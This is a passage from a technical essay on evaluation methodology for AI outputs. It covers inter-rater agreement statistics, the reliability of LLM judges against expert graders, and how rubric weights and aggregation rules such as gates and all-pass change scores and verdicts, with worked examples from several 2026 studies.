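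*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using an LLM judge on four sets of responses that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table shows the average gap between GPT-4.1's score as the judge and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

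| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Expert's items, one call each | not tested | not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Sub-criteria written by a model | 13.6% | 23.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt tuned on synthetic responses | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

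The simplest method had the lowest error in three columns and nearly the lowest in the fourth. Dev and colleagues suspect that rewriting the rubric added noise and that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic responses too closely.

The fourth row covers only sub-criteria that a language model invented, with weights the researchers fitted to synthetic responses. Poor sub-criteria or poor weights could explain the errors, so the result is not strong evidence against splitting rubrics in general. The third row is more relevant to expert-written rubrics, and its results were mixed. On the biology questions, marking one item at a time cut the error of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%. Two other small models improved slightly and two larger ones got slightly worse. With only 48 questions, chance could explain the smaller differences. On the DNA orders, all five models did worse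 when marking one item at a time.

These figures describe total scores, and a judge that wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another still gets the total right. Evaluators who need only a total can reasonably start with one prompt, as Dev and colleagues recommend. If they need to know which sub-claim failed, they should compare the judge's mark on each sub-claim with an expert's, whichever method the judge used.

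### Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and F1

Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each mark ten epidemic submissions on all ten criteria, which gives 100 pairs of marks.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Expert: not met | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs in which the two marks are the same. Here it is 91%, although the judge recognised only one of the six failures. A judge that marked everything "met" without reading it would have reached 94%.

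*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both graders kept their overall rates of "met" but assigned the marks at random. They would both mark "met" in 0.94 × 0.95 of cases and both mark "not met" in 0.06 × 0.05, which adds up to 0.896. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these graders barely agree beyond chance. The judge that marks everything "met" has a kappa of exactly 0.

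The same raw agreement can also yield a high kappa. If the graders had both said "met" 46 times and both said "not met" 45 times, with the same nine disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.82.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here the observed disagreement is 9%. The chance figure is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 200 (189 "met" and 11 "not met") differ, which is 2 × 189 × 11 / (200 × 199), or 10.4%, so alpha is 0.14. For two graders and binary marks, alpha is usually close to kappa, but it also works with more than two graders, with missing marks and with ordered scales, where a 1 against a 5 can count as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

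*F1* treats one grader, usually the expert, as correct. It combines precision, the share of the judge's "met" marks that are right, with recall, the share of the truly met criteria that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "met", precision is 90/95 and recall is 90/94, so F1 is 0.95. For "not met", precision is 1/5 and recall is 1/6, so F1 is 0.18. Averaging the two F1 values gives a macro F1 of 0.57. A reader who sees a single F1 value needs to know which of these it is.

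The low agreement partly reflects the sample, which contains only six failures. If the judge had caught two more of them, kappa would have risen from 0.13 to 0.42. Six failures are too few to assess a judge, so an evaluator should include more failed work in the test set and publish the full table of marks.

The agreement statistic also has to fit the grading design. Caban says to use Cohen's kappa only when the same two graders mark every item, Fleiss' kappa when a fixed number of three or more graders assign categories, and alpha for larger panels with ordered scales or whenever marks are missing. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that he examined, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, and five had no grading study, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

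### Where physicians disagree

The largest analysis of expert disagreement on AI rubrics, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), covers 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave to AI responses to health questions. Each mark recorded whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The marks covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of marks and disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

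The researchers then divided the variance in the marks according to its source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was for | 15.8% |
| Everything else, including the particular case | 81.8% |

The first row measures how much physicians differ in overall strictness. The difference is small, so replacing strict or lenient physicians would achieve little. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The second row shows that some criteria are met more often than others, which is not in itself disagreement. When the researchers modelled disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

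The 81.8% includes differences in response quality as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no separate term for quality. Good responses meet criteria that bad ones fail, even when all physicians agree. A rough calculation separates the two sources. If two marks on the same case differ 22% of the time, the variance within cases is half that, 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 60% of the total variance comes from physicians marking the same case differently, and perhaps 20% to 25% comes from differences between responses that they agree about.

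Two physicians may mark a case differently because they hold stable but different views about that kind of case, or because either might give a different mark on another day. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, since no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

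Missing information had a clearer effect. In a subset of 8,526 cases, physicians had labelled each question by its type of uncertainty in a separate group process. Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. The rate was 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer, about the same as with no uncertainty. An evaluator can add missing context to a question, such as the patient's age or medication. But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better questions.

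Disagreement was also highest on borderline outputs, reaching 38.5% among responses with a pass rate below one half and falling to 1.9% among those that almost every physician passed. This is partly arithmetic, because the researchers used the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement, and a pass rate near 50% requires a split. When they left out the case in question and measured the response's quality from its other marks, the pattern weakened but remained.

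This matters for pass or fail verdicts because borderline marks often decide them. Suppose a submission clearly meets five of ten criteria, clearly fails three, and has an even chance on each of the other two. Two graders would agree on 90% of the marks on average. If passing requires six criteria, each grader passes the submission with probability 0.75, and they reach the same verdict only 62.5% of the time. If it requires five or eight, they always agree. High average agreement on marks is therefore weak evidence that graders will agree on the verdict for a submission near the pass threshold, and extra graders are most useful for such submissions.

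### Testing LLM judges

Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand on each leaf criterion, then tested their judge against those grades. Their chosen model, o3-mini, reached a macro F1 of 0.83 at $66 per paper. OpenAI's o1 reached 0.84 at $830 per paper, and random marking scored 0.49, so o3-mini was a sensible choice. However, the team had written the test replications from scratch or adapted them from the papers' original code. Submissions from AI agents may fail in other ways, and F1 could be lower on them.

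A judge's F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other on the same material. On HealthBench, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians at a macro F1 of about 0.71, while physicians agree with each other at between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a judge as another physician, whereas Starace and colleagues say their judge is less accurate than an expert, even though its F1 is higher. But matching experts is a low standard when they often disagree with each other.

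Switching LLM judges can change a verdict even when the judges agree fairly well. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges mark three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. The judges gave the same mark 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

| System | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% |
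| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

Both judges rank the three systems in the same order, so either could be used to choose among them. With a cut score of 70%, however, the first judge would fail all three and the second would pass two.

Adding more judges does not always improve agreement. On the chatbot conversations, a panel of three models from different companies matched the reference marks 57.1% of the time, while its best member alone matched them 60.4% of the time. Caban cites a similar result from another study, in which a single LLM judge had a kappa of 0.57 with human graders and a panel of three had 0.43. A program that searched for expected phrases had a kappa of only 0.05, and two humans had 0.84 with each other.

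Several studies find that LLM judges give too much credit. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five judges scored assessments of business risk an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payment-industry experts did. Abdoli and colleagues found that four of their five judges were more lenient than a human expert, while the fifth, GPT-5.4, was slightly stricter. Another judge, Grok 4.3, was only 2 percentage points too generous on average because its errors in both directions mostly cancelled out, but it had the largest typical error, at 13 points. An evaluator should therefore report both the average error with its sign and the average size of the errors, since a judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

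Subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores will not always correct for leniency. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points above human raters on a five-point scale, but work done with Claude models only 0.16 points above. Subtracting the same amount from both would still leave the GPT work with an advantage.

For AI agents, the most worrying form of leniency is passing a run that failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened on τ-bench in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A judge with a generic rubric passed 17.3% of the failed runs, and the same judge with a rubric developed from runs with known outcomes passed 11.5%. The difference is only three runs, and the judge was a small model, so this is weak evidence for the method. The false-pass rate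 is still worth reporting separately. In the table of 100 marks above, it was five out of six. Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass puts a broken agent into use while a false failure only requires another attempt, although in a test for dangerous capabilities the false failure is usually the worse mistake.

LLM judges are not always lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites studies in which LLM judges scored essays lower than humans did and penalized small errors that humans overlooked. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that false alarms were the main problem with a judge in everyday use in education.

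One likely reason for the mixed results is that rubrics differ in how much they leave to the judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used exams with official answers and found that the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. The criteria for research assistants fit this explanation. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

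### Proposed minimum values

Caban proposes minimum alphas that rise with the consequences of the decision: 0.67 for exploratory tests of capability, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias and risk, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a model can be deployed or complies with regulations. The first comes from Krippendorff, who treated 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative conclusions and 0.80 as the level for reliable ones. Caban himself linked 0.70 and 0.80 to these AI decisions. Elsewhere in the paper, he admits that a similar minimum of 0.70 is a round number just above Krippendorff's.

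The case for fixed minimums is that they stop evaluators from calling whatever value they get "good agreement". Caban cites a paper that described an alpha of 0.585 as "decent" without saying by what standard. He also argues that a value below the minimum suggests that nobody has defined the quality well enough to measure it. In one study he cites, three psychiatrists rated AI responses on mental health and had an alpha of −0.20. They agreed less than chance would predict, so lowering the minimum would not have made their ratings usable.

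The main objection to a minimum alpha is that alpha depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the graders. The two examples above both had 91% raw agreement, yet alpha was 0.14 in one and 0.82 in the other. An evaluator could reach 0.80 by filling the test set with obvious successes and obvious failures, without learning whether graders agree on borderline outputs. A minimum is therefore meaningful only if the sample resembles the outputs that the decision will depend on.

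Experts may also be unable to reach an alpha of 0.80. The HealthBench figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.36 among physicians. With 77% of marks "met", two random marks would differ about 35% of the time, and the physicians' marks actually differed 22.5% of the time. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging marks from about seven physicians per case would raise reliability to 0.80, assuming their errors are independent. But a total score averages over many criteria, so it can be more reliable than the individual marks. A minimum alpha for single marks could therefore rule out a test whose total score is reliable enough.

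Alpha also cannot reveal an error that all the graders share, and it is meaningless when a program is the only grader.

Caban's survey shows a reasonable way to handle a low alpha. He judged that about 80% of the 55 papers misused or omitted agreement statistics, but when three language models repeated his coding, alpha for that judgement was 0.54, below his lowest minimum. He kept the figure, published the range across the four graders (61% to 84%) and based his main argument on the simpler count of 26 papers, where alpha was 0.83. Evaluators whose alpha falls below a minimum can similarly find out which criteria cause the disagreement and report how the verdict changes between graders. For deployment decisions, they should also report the false-pass and false-failure rates on borderline outputs, because overall alpha could be 0.80 even if those outputs were graded poorly.

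## Assigning weights

After grading, the evaluator has a list of marks and has to decide how much each one is worth. That means choosing the weights w in the weighted average

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

### Equal weights

If all ten criteria in the epidemic example have the same weight, each is worth 10% of the score. Building has four criteria, so it counts for 40%, while running and validating count for 30% each. Building counts for more only because it took one more criterion to describe, not because anyone decided it matters most.

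The evaluator could instead give each sub-claim a third of the total and divide that third equally among its criteria. Or they could decide that validating matters most and give it 60%.

| Weighting | Building, running, validating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal criteria | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Equal sub-claims | 33.3% each | 0.667 | 0.611 |
| Emphasis on validating | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.40 | 0.633 |

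Model A leads under both equal schemes and Model B leads under the third. Rewriting the rubric can also change which model leads. Suppose the author splits each validating criterion in two, and both halves get the old mark. If criteria are weighted equally, Model B now leads Model A by 8/13 (0.62) to 7/13 (0.54), although the work and the graders' opinion of it are unchanged. If sub-claims are weighted equally, the split doesn't change either score.

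Even a weight of 60% on validating does little to reward a correct result, because it is split equally among three criteria. Model B earns 40% of the total for comparing a wrong figure with the published one and reporting that figure's spread. An evaluator who cares about the correct result has to put the weight on criterion 8 itself or make that criterion a gate.

### Trees and importance ratings

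In a rubric with several levels, the designer can set weights at each branching and multiply them to get each criterion's share of the total. If a sub-claim carries 60% of the total and a criterion carries a third of that sub-claim, the criterion is worth 20%. PaperBench weights its rubric trees this way. Adding a criterion then reduces only the weights of other criteria under the same sub-claim, so a designer can describe one part in more detail without making it count for more.

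In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a tree to score research reports that AI agents write about Chinese companies, industries and policies. They collected 3,079 reports by professional analysts and extracted 921 questions that such reports answer. Each question has several required results, and each result has several yes-or-no checkpoints. The score for a question is the average over its results, so a result with more checkpoints doesn't get more weight.

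A "consensus" question, which most analysts' reports of that type address, counts 10, and a "differentiating" question, which only a minority address, counts 20. Wang and colleagues chose these weights to reward depth of analysis and fixed them before looking at the agents' results. Differentiating questions make up 45% of the set but carry about 62% of the weight.

Many designers rate the importance of each criterion directly. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a question about the capital of France. One response answers correctly but has no heading or friendly closing, while another has both but gets the capital wrong. If the rubric has one criterion for each of these three features, equal weights give the correct response 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. Rating correctness 5 and the other two criteria 1 each changes the scores to 5/7 and 2/7.

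Experts can supply the ratings, but their time is expensive, so designers often ask a language model. Yang and colleagues suspect that models are bad at assigning numbers to a whole list at once, and ask a simpler question: which of these two criteria is more important for this task? The model compares every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. They record the results in a table in which

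- aᵢⱼ = α if criterion i is more important than criterion j,
- aᵢⱼ = 1/α if it is less important, and
- aᵢⱼ = 1 if neither is more important or the two answers conflict.

Here α is a fixed number above 1. If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, some set of weights satisfies aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ for every pair. In general, the weights come from the table's principal eigenvector, the solution of Aw = λw with the largest λ. The comparisons can contradict each other, for example when the model ranks the first criterion above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. If they contradict each other too much, the model compares all the pairs again, given its earlier answers and reasons.

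In the example about France, α = 3 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correct response wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 2 the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two responses tie. The comparisons rank the criteria by importance, but the size of the gaps still depends on the α that the researchers picked. Long rubrics also need many comparisons. Ten criteria need 90, and a PaperBench tree of average size would need about 170,000.

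### Negative points for harmful content

A rubric should deduct points for some faults. Suppose each of the ten epidemic criteria is worth one point, and an output loses three points if it claims to have confirmed the published figure when its own figure differs. If Model B made that claim, its score would fall from 6/10 to 3/10.

The evaluator could turn the penalty into a reward by giving three points to every output that doesn't make the false claim. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instruct the model that drafts their rubrics to word such criteria this way, beginning with "The response does not". With the reward, Model A would score 10/13, or 77%, and Model B 6/13, or 46%. The change never alters the order of two outputs on a single task, but it raises every score below the maximum and brings the scores closer together. An empty submission would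 earn 3/13, or 23%, because it doesn't make the false claim. A cut score that suited the penalty version would therefore be too lenient for the reward version.

A report can still offset a penalty by meeting other criteria, and three are enough to cancel the false claim. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule for reports that substitute an easier analysis for the required one. For example, a report might compare a company with the industry average when the rubric requires a comparison with named competitors. The required result then scores zero, however many of its checkpoints the report meets, but the rest of the report keeps its credit.

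Such faults are rare, which makes the marks for them less dependable. Wang and colleagues had two LLM judges look for substitutes in 25,164 places. The first found 262 and the second found 151. They agreed on 99.0% of the places, but kappa was only 0.39, which implies that the second judge found only about 80 of the first judge's 262. A second grader should check any single mark that would take away 30% of a model's score.

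### Weights by the grader's certainty

An LLM judge usually returns "met" or "not met" without a confidence level. Pan and colleagues note that format checks are usually clear-cut, while tone and helpfulness are harder to judge. They give less weight to marks for which the judge's confidence seems low.

They put each criterion to the judge in six prompts with different wording and the same meaning, and take the majority answer as the mark. The distance s is the share of answers that disagree with that mark, so it is 0 for a unanimous judge and 1/6 for a five-to-one split. They then compare s with about 2,000 reference marks for which they know the correct answer. The distance for a reference mark is the share of the judge's answers that were wrong. The weight, before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, is

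weight = (1 + number of reference marks with a distance of at least s) / (1 + number of reference marks)

A unanimous mark gets a weight of 1, because every distance is at least 0. If 399 of 1,999 reference marks had a distance of at least 1/6, a mark with a five-to-one split would get a weight of 400/2,000, or 0.2.

This calculation is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. It guarantees that a mark will be both correct and given a weight of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other level. This holds only if the reference marks are typical of the new ones. There is no matching guarantee for wrong marks, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so a mistake that the judge repeats in all six prompts gets full weight.

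Certainty weights also make scores harder to interpret. Suppose an output meets six of ten criteria, so its score with equal weights is 0.60. If the judge is sure of the six successes but gives the four failures a weight of only 0.2 each, the score rises to 6/6.8, or 0.88. If the weights are reversed, the score falls to 1.2/5.2, or 0.23. Certainty weights may be acceptable for picking the better of two answers, but they are hard to defend for a pass or fail verdict, especially on dangerous capabilities, where doubt about a success would lower the score and make the model look safer. It would be better to keep the weights fixed and send the uncertain marks to another grader.

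### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion with a large weight can have little influence on which model comes out ahead. The gap between two models is

S(A) − S(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

where a and b are their marks, so any criterion on which both get the same mark drops out. Models A and B have the same mark on five of the ten criteria, including criterion 8, which neither met. Model A leads on three of the others and Model B on two, so the ranking depends only on whether those three outweigh those two.

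The same thing happens with many models. If a share p of them meets a criterion, the standard deviation of its marks is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when half of them meet it and 0.14 when 98% do. Suppose a rubric gives 60% of the weight to a criterion that 98% of models meet and 40% to an unrelated one that half of them meet. The first accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the total score, despite its larger weight. It can still affect whether models pass, because nearly every model gets 60% of the points from it and would pass a cut score of 0.55 without meeting the other criterion.

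Correlated criteria, by contrast, can together have more influence than the designer intended. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a response about longer hours makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. With equal weights, it outscores a more informative response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks.

In a benchmark of consulting work, the correlations among five criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. If every pair had the same correlation r, the average of the five scores would vary as much as the average of 5/(1 + 4r) independent scores, which is 1.8 for r = 0.45 and 1.3 for r = 0.74. A rubric with five criteria may therefore measure little more than one thing.

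Scores on different criteria can be correlated even when the criteria don't overlap. Models that are good at one part of the work may also be good at the others, or graders may let a general impression affect every mark. A formula that reduces the weight of correlated criteria does so whatever the cause, so it may reduce the weight of the ability that the evaluator most wants to measure. It is safer to read the criteria for overlap first.

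High correlations between criteria also make the choice of weights less important for ranking. Suppose the evaluator raises one of five equally variable criteria from 20% to 60% of the weight and gives the others 10% each. If the criteria were independent, the correlation between the old and new totals would be 0.71. With the correlations in the consulting benchmark, it would be between 0.91 and 0.97.

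### Evidence on whether weights matter

*From Structure to Validity* tests this by keeping the criteria and the marks fixed and changing only how they are combined. The researchers measured how often the higher score went to the response that people preferred.

| Weighting | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judge: Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings from 1 to 5 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weights passed down a tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
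| List, adjusted for correlated criteria | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree, adjusted within each branch | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The best and worst schemes differ by 1.0 points with one judge and 1.9 with the other, and the best scheme differs between judges. This is good evidence that an elaborate formula adds little to simple ratings. The experiment did not include equal weights, so it provides no evidence on whether ratings are better than them.

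Yang and colleagues did make that comparison, also with the criteria and marks fixed, and found that their pairwise method beat equal weights on all six benchmarks they tried. Pan and colleagues give the number of response pairs in five of the six, so the gains on those five can be expressed as numbers of pairs. Some gains are not whole numbers because a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Equal weights | Importance weights | Gain in pairs |
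|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 77.1% | 79.5% | 27.5 |
| ResearchQA | 169 | 58.3% | 61.2% | 5 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 387 | 74.0% | 76.9% | 11 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 456 | 80.5% | 81.8% | 6 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 480 | 72.0% | 76.2% | 20 |

On the sixth benchmark, JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.3%. Gains of five or six pairs could easily be chance, and the researchers chose α and the limit on contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the results. But they repeated the comparison with four other judges, and importance weights did better in 29 of the 30 combinations of judge and benchmark. These are not 30 independent tests, because the combinations share the same response pairs, but the consistency makes a small real gain likely.

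The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When Yang and colleagues asked a model for weights, those weights performed between 0.9 points worse and 0.8 points better than equal weights. On RubricBench, adjusting for correlated criteria improved on the model's direct weights by 0.2 points. *From Structure to Validity* draws its preference data from RubricBench and also finds little difference between similar schemes. With the four other judges, the pairwise method beat equal weights on RubricBench by only 0.4 to 1.3 points.

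Ties may explain part of the gain. With equal weights and only a few criteria, two responses often get the same score, and each tie earns half a point. Unequal weights break most ties. If 20% of the pairs were tied and the new weights picked the preferred response in 60% of them, accuracy would rise by 2 percentage points without correcting any wrong rankings. Ratings from 1 to 5 already break many ties, so the other schemes in *From Structure to Validity* have less to gain. Breaking ties is useful for choosing between two responses, but not for deciding whether one model passes.

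Pan and colleagues report larger gains for certainty weights, from 1.5 to 13.4 points over equal weights across three judges and five benchmarks. But their full method also changes the marks by replacing a single judgement with a majority of six. Compared with equal weights on the same majority marks, certainty weights gain 1.3 to 7.7 points. These weights add information about how the judge answered the other prompts, whereas the method in *From Structure to Validity* only rearranges information already in the marks. A simpler way to use the six answers would be to mark each criterion with the share of answers that were "met". Pan and colleagues did not test this, so the gain may come more from asking six times than from the conformal formula. The two papers that find gains also share five authors and most of their benchmarks, so they are not fully independent.

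These studies compare pairs of responses, while *RubricAtlas* ranks ten AI agents over 98 tasks. Wang and colleagues recalculated the ranking with different weights and used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with the original, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair that changes order lowers τ by about 0.04.

| Consensus to differentiating weight | τ | Pairs that change order | Leader |
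|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1:3 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2:1 | 0.73 | 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Differentiating questions only | 0.87 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Consensus questions only | 0.60 | 9 | GLM-5.3 |

Claude also stayed first under two schemes that weighted questions by how often analysts' reports address them. It lost the lead only when Wang and colleagues dropped the differentiating questions, and then by 0.3 points. Even under the original weights, its lead of 2.0 points over GLM-5.3 had a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the change of leader is weak evidence that the weights matter. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro moved more, from seventh under the original weights to second on consensus questions alone, because it answered those questions about as well as the leaders but did much worse on the rest.

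The scores changed far more than the ranking. Claude scored 67.1 on consensus questions, 54.2 on differentiating ones and 59.5 overall. With a cut score of 60, nine of the ten agents would pass on consensus questions alone, but none would pass on differentiating questions alone or under the original weights. Pass or fail verdicts can therefore change with the weights even when the ranking barely does.

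Evaluators can check this for their own rubric by recalculating the verdict across the range of weights a reasonable colleague might choose. For Models A and B, suppose validating gets a share v of the weight, and building and running split the rest equally. Model B overtakes Model A once v exceeds about 38%. With a cut score of 0.60, Model A passes if v is at most 40%, and Model B passes if v is at least 20%. An evaluator who thinks validating deserves between 25% and 35% can therefore report with some confidence that both models pass. If the reasonable range runs from 30% to 60%, Model A's verdict depends on the weight, and the evaluator should say so next to the score.

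## Combining criteria into one result

Weights determine how much each criterion counts in an average, but averaging is only one way to combine marks into a result. A different rule for combining them can reverse the verdict even if every mark and weight stays the same.

The scores to combine are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1. They can be marks for single criteria or scores for whole sub-claims.

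| Rule | Formula | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ | Strengths can replace one another, or the aim is to measure progress |
| All-pass | 1 if every score is 1, otherwise 0 | Every part is necessary |
| Share above a line | number of scores that reach the line / n | Each part has an adequate level, and exceeding it adds nothing |
| Gate, then average | 0 if a gate fails, otherwise an average | A few parts are necessary and the rest add value |
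| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ) | The scores are speeds and the claim is about total time |

When each criterion is marked as met or not met, the share of criteria met equals the average with equal weights. The two can differ when scores have more than two values. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.4 average 0.8, while three scores of 0.6 average 0.6. But with a threshold of 0.5, only two of the three scores in the first set pass, while all three in the second set do.

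Suppose a pass requires a score of 0.6 or more (the next section covers how such a threshold is set). Model A met every criterion except the three for validating, while Model B met two of the four for building and two of the three for each of the other sub-claims.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten criteria | 0.70, pass | 0.60, pass |
| Share of sub-claims at least half met | 0.67, pass | 1.00, pass |
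| Gate on half of validation, then average | 0, fail | 0.60, pass |
| Harmonic mean of the three sub-claims | 0, fail | 0.60, pass |
| All-pass | 0, fail | 0, fail |

An evaluator can choose among these rules by asking whether someone relying on the output would accept a worse result on one criterion for a better result on another. A reader of a literature review might accept thinner coverage of old papers for better coverage of recent ones, so an average suits that claim. Nobody who needs an experiment reproduced would accept a wrong result for tidier code. Building, running and validating are all necessary, and so is criterion 8, which requires the simulated fall in cases to be close to the published one. Neither model met criterion 8, so both should fail, and only the all-pass rule produces that result here.

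A gate on criterion 8 would also fail both models, and it would be less brittle than the all-pass rule. The all-pass rule may be too strict because it treats all ten criteria as necessary, even criterion 10. An evaluator can use the criteria that are essential to the claim as gates and average the rest. The plain average is still the most informative of the five methods for showing how far each model got.

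### What a gate does to partial credit

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses gates throughout its rubrics. It tests AI systems that search the web on 130 tasks, each with a rubric tree like those in PaperBench. Its designers label each entry in the tree critical or non-critical, and a higher entry gets its score from the entries below it:

- 0 if any critical entry scores below 1,
- the average of the non-critical entries if every critical entry scores 1, and
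- 1 if every critical entry scores 1 and there are no others.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so a list that exceeds it scores 0. Each piece is non-critical, but its requirements are all critical, so a piece counts only if it meets every one. If the list is within budget and three pieces count, the score is 3/5. Some entries also depend on earlier ones. If a system has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, finding the wrong paper automatically fails the email entry too.

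Under this rule, critical entries earn no credit and only determine whether the others count. Model B's 0.60 in the table above includes its two validation marks. If validation served only as a gate, Model B would be scored on the other seven criteria, of which it met four, and would fail with 0.57. *Mind2Web 2* would also require full marks on a critical part, and Model B has only two out of three. "Gate, then average" is therefore too vague a description for anyone else to recalculate the score.

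Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, borrowed the tree for 120 tasks in PowerPoint but changed the formula. They found that the gate often gave nothing to an agent that had made real progress. In one task, an agent had to add a circle to a diagram, position it correctly and update a second diagram. It added the circle but did neither of the other two things, and the gate would have scored it 0. Their formula is

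score = C − 0.3 × (1 − N), or 0 if that is negative

where C is the average of the critical entries and N the average of the non-critical ones. Failing every non-critical entry costs at most 0.3. Suppose a task has two critical and two non-critical entries.

| Entries met | Gate, then average | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One critical, both non-critical | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both critical, no non-critical | 0 | 0.70 |
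| Both critical, one non-critical | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The two rules differ most in the middle row, where an attempt does everything essential and nothing else. It scores 0 under the *Mind2Web 2* formula but would pass a cut score of 0.6 under the penalty formula. The *Mind2Web 2* formula makes sense when critical entries are preconditions, such as a budget, and the value lies in the other entries. The penalty formula is better when the critical entries are themselves the substance of the task, as in most slide editing.

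Partial credit is also harder to grade than complete success or failure. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare attempts with a known degree of completion and checked whether the rubric score fell in the expected range. The score was in range for every attempt with no progress and 89% of perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. The scores still largely followed the order of the categories (Kendall's τ = 0.77). A rule that passes a model for partial progress therefore relies on the least accurate part of the scale.

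### Strict and relaxed scores

The consulting benchmark discussed above under correlated criteria has a different kind of gate. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three research agents 70 tasks written by consultants. Each task has about 15 yes-or-no checks, and an expert also rated every response from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including data integrity and analytical rigour. The relaxed score takes half its points from the checks and half from the ratings. The strict score is the same, except that a rating of 0 on any of the five criteria reduces the response's total score to 0.

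| Agent | Relaxed score | Strict score | Responses with a 0 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.51 | 61.44 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.15 | 52.56 | 21 of 70 |
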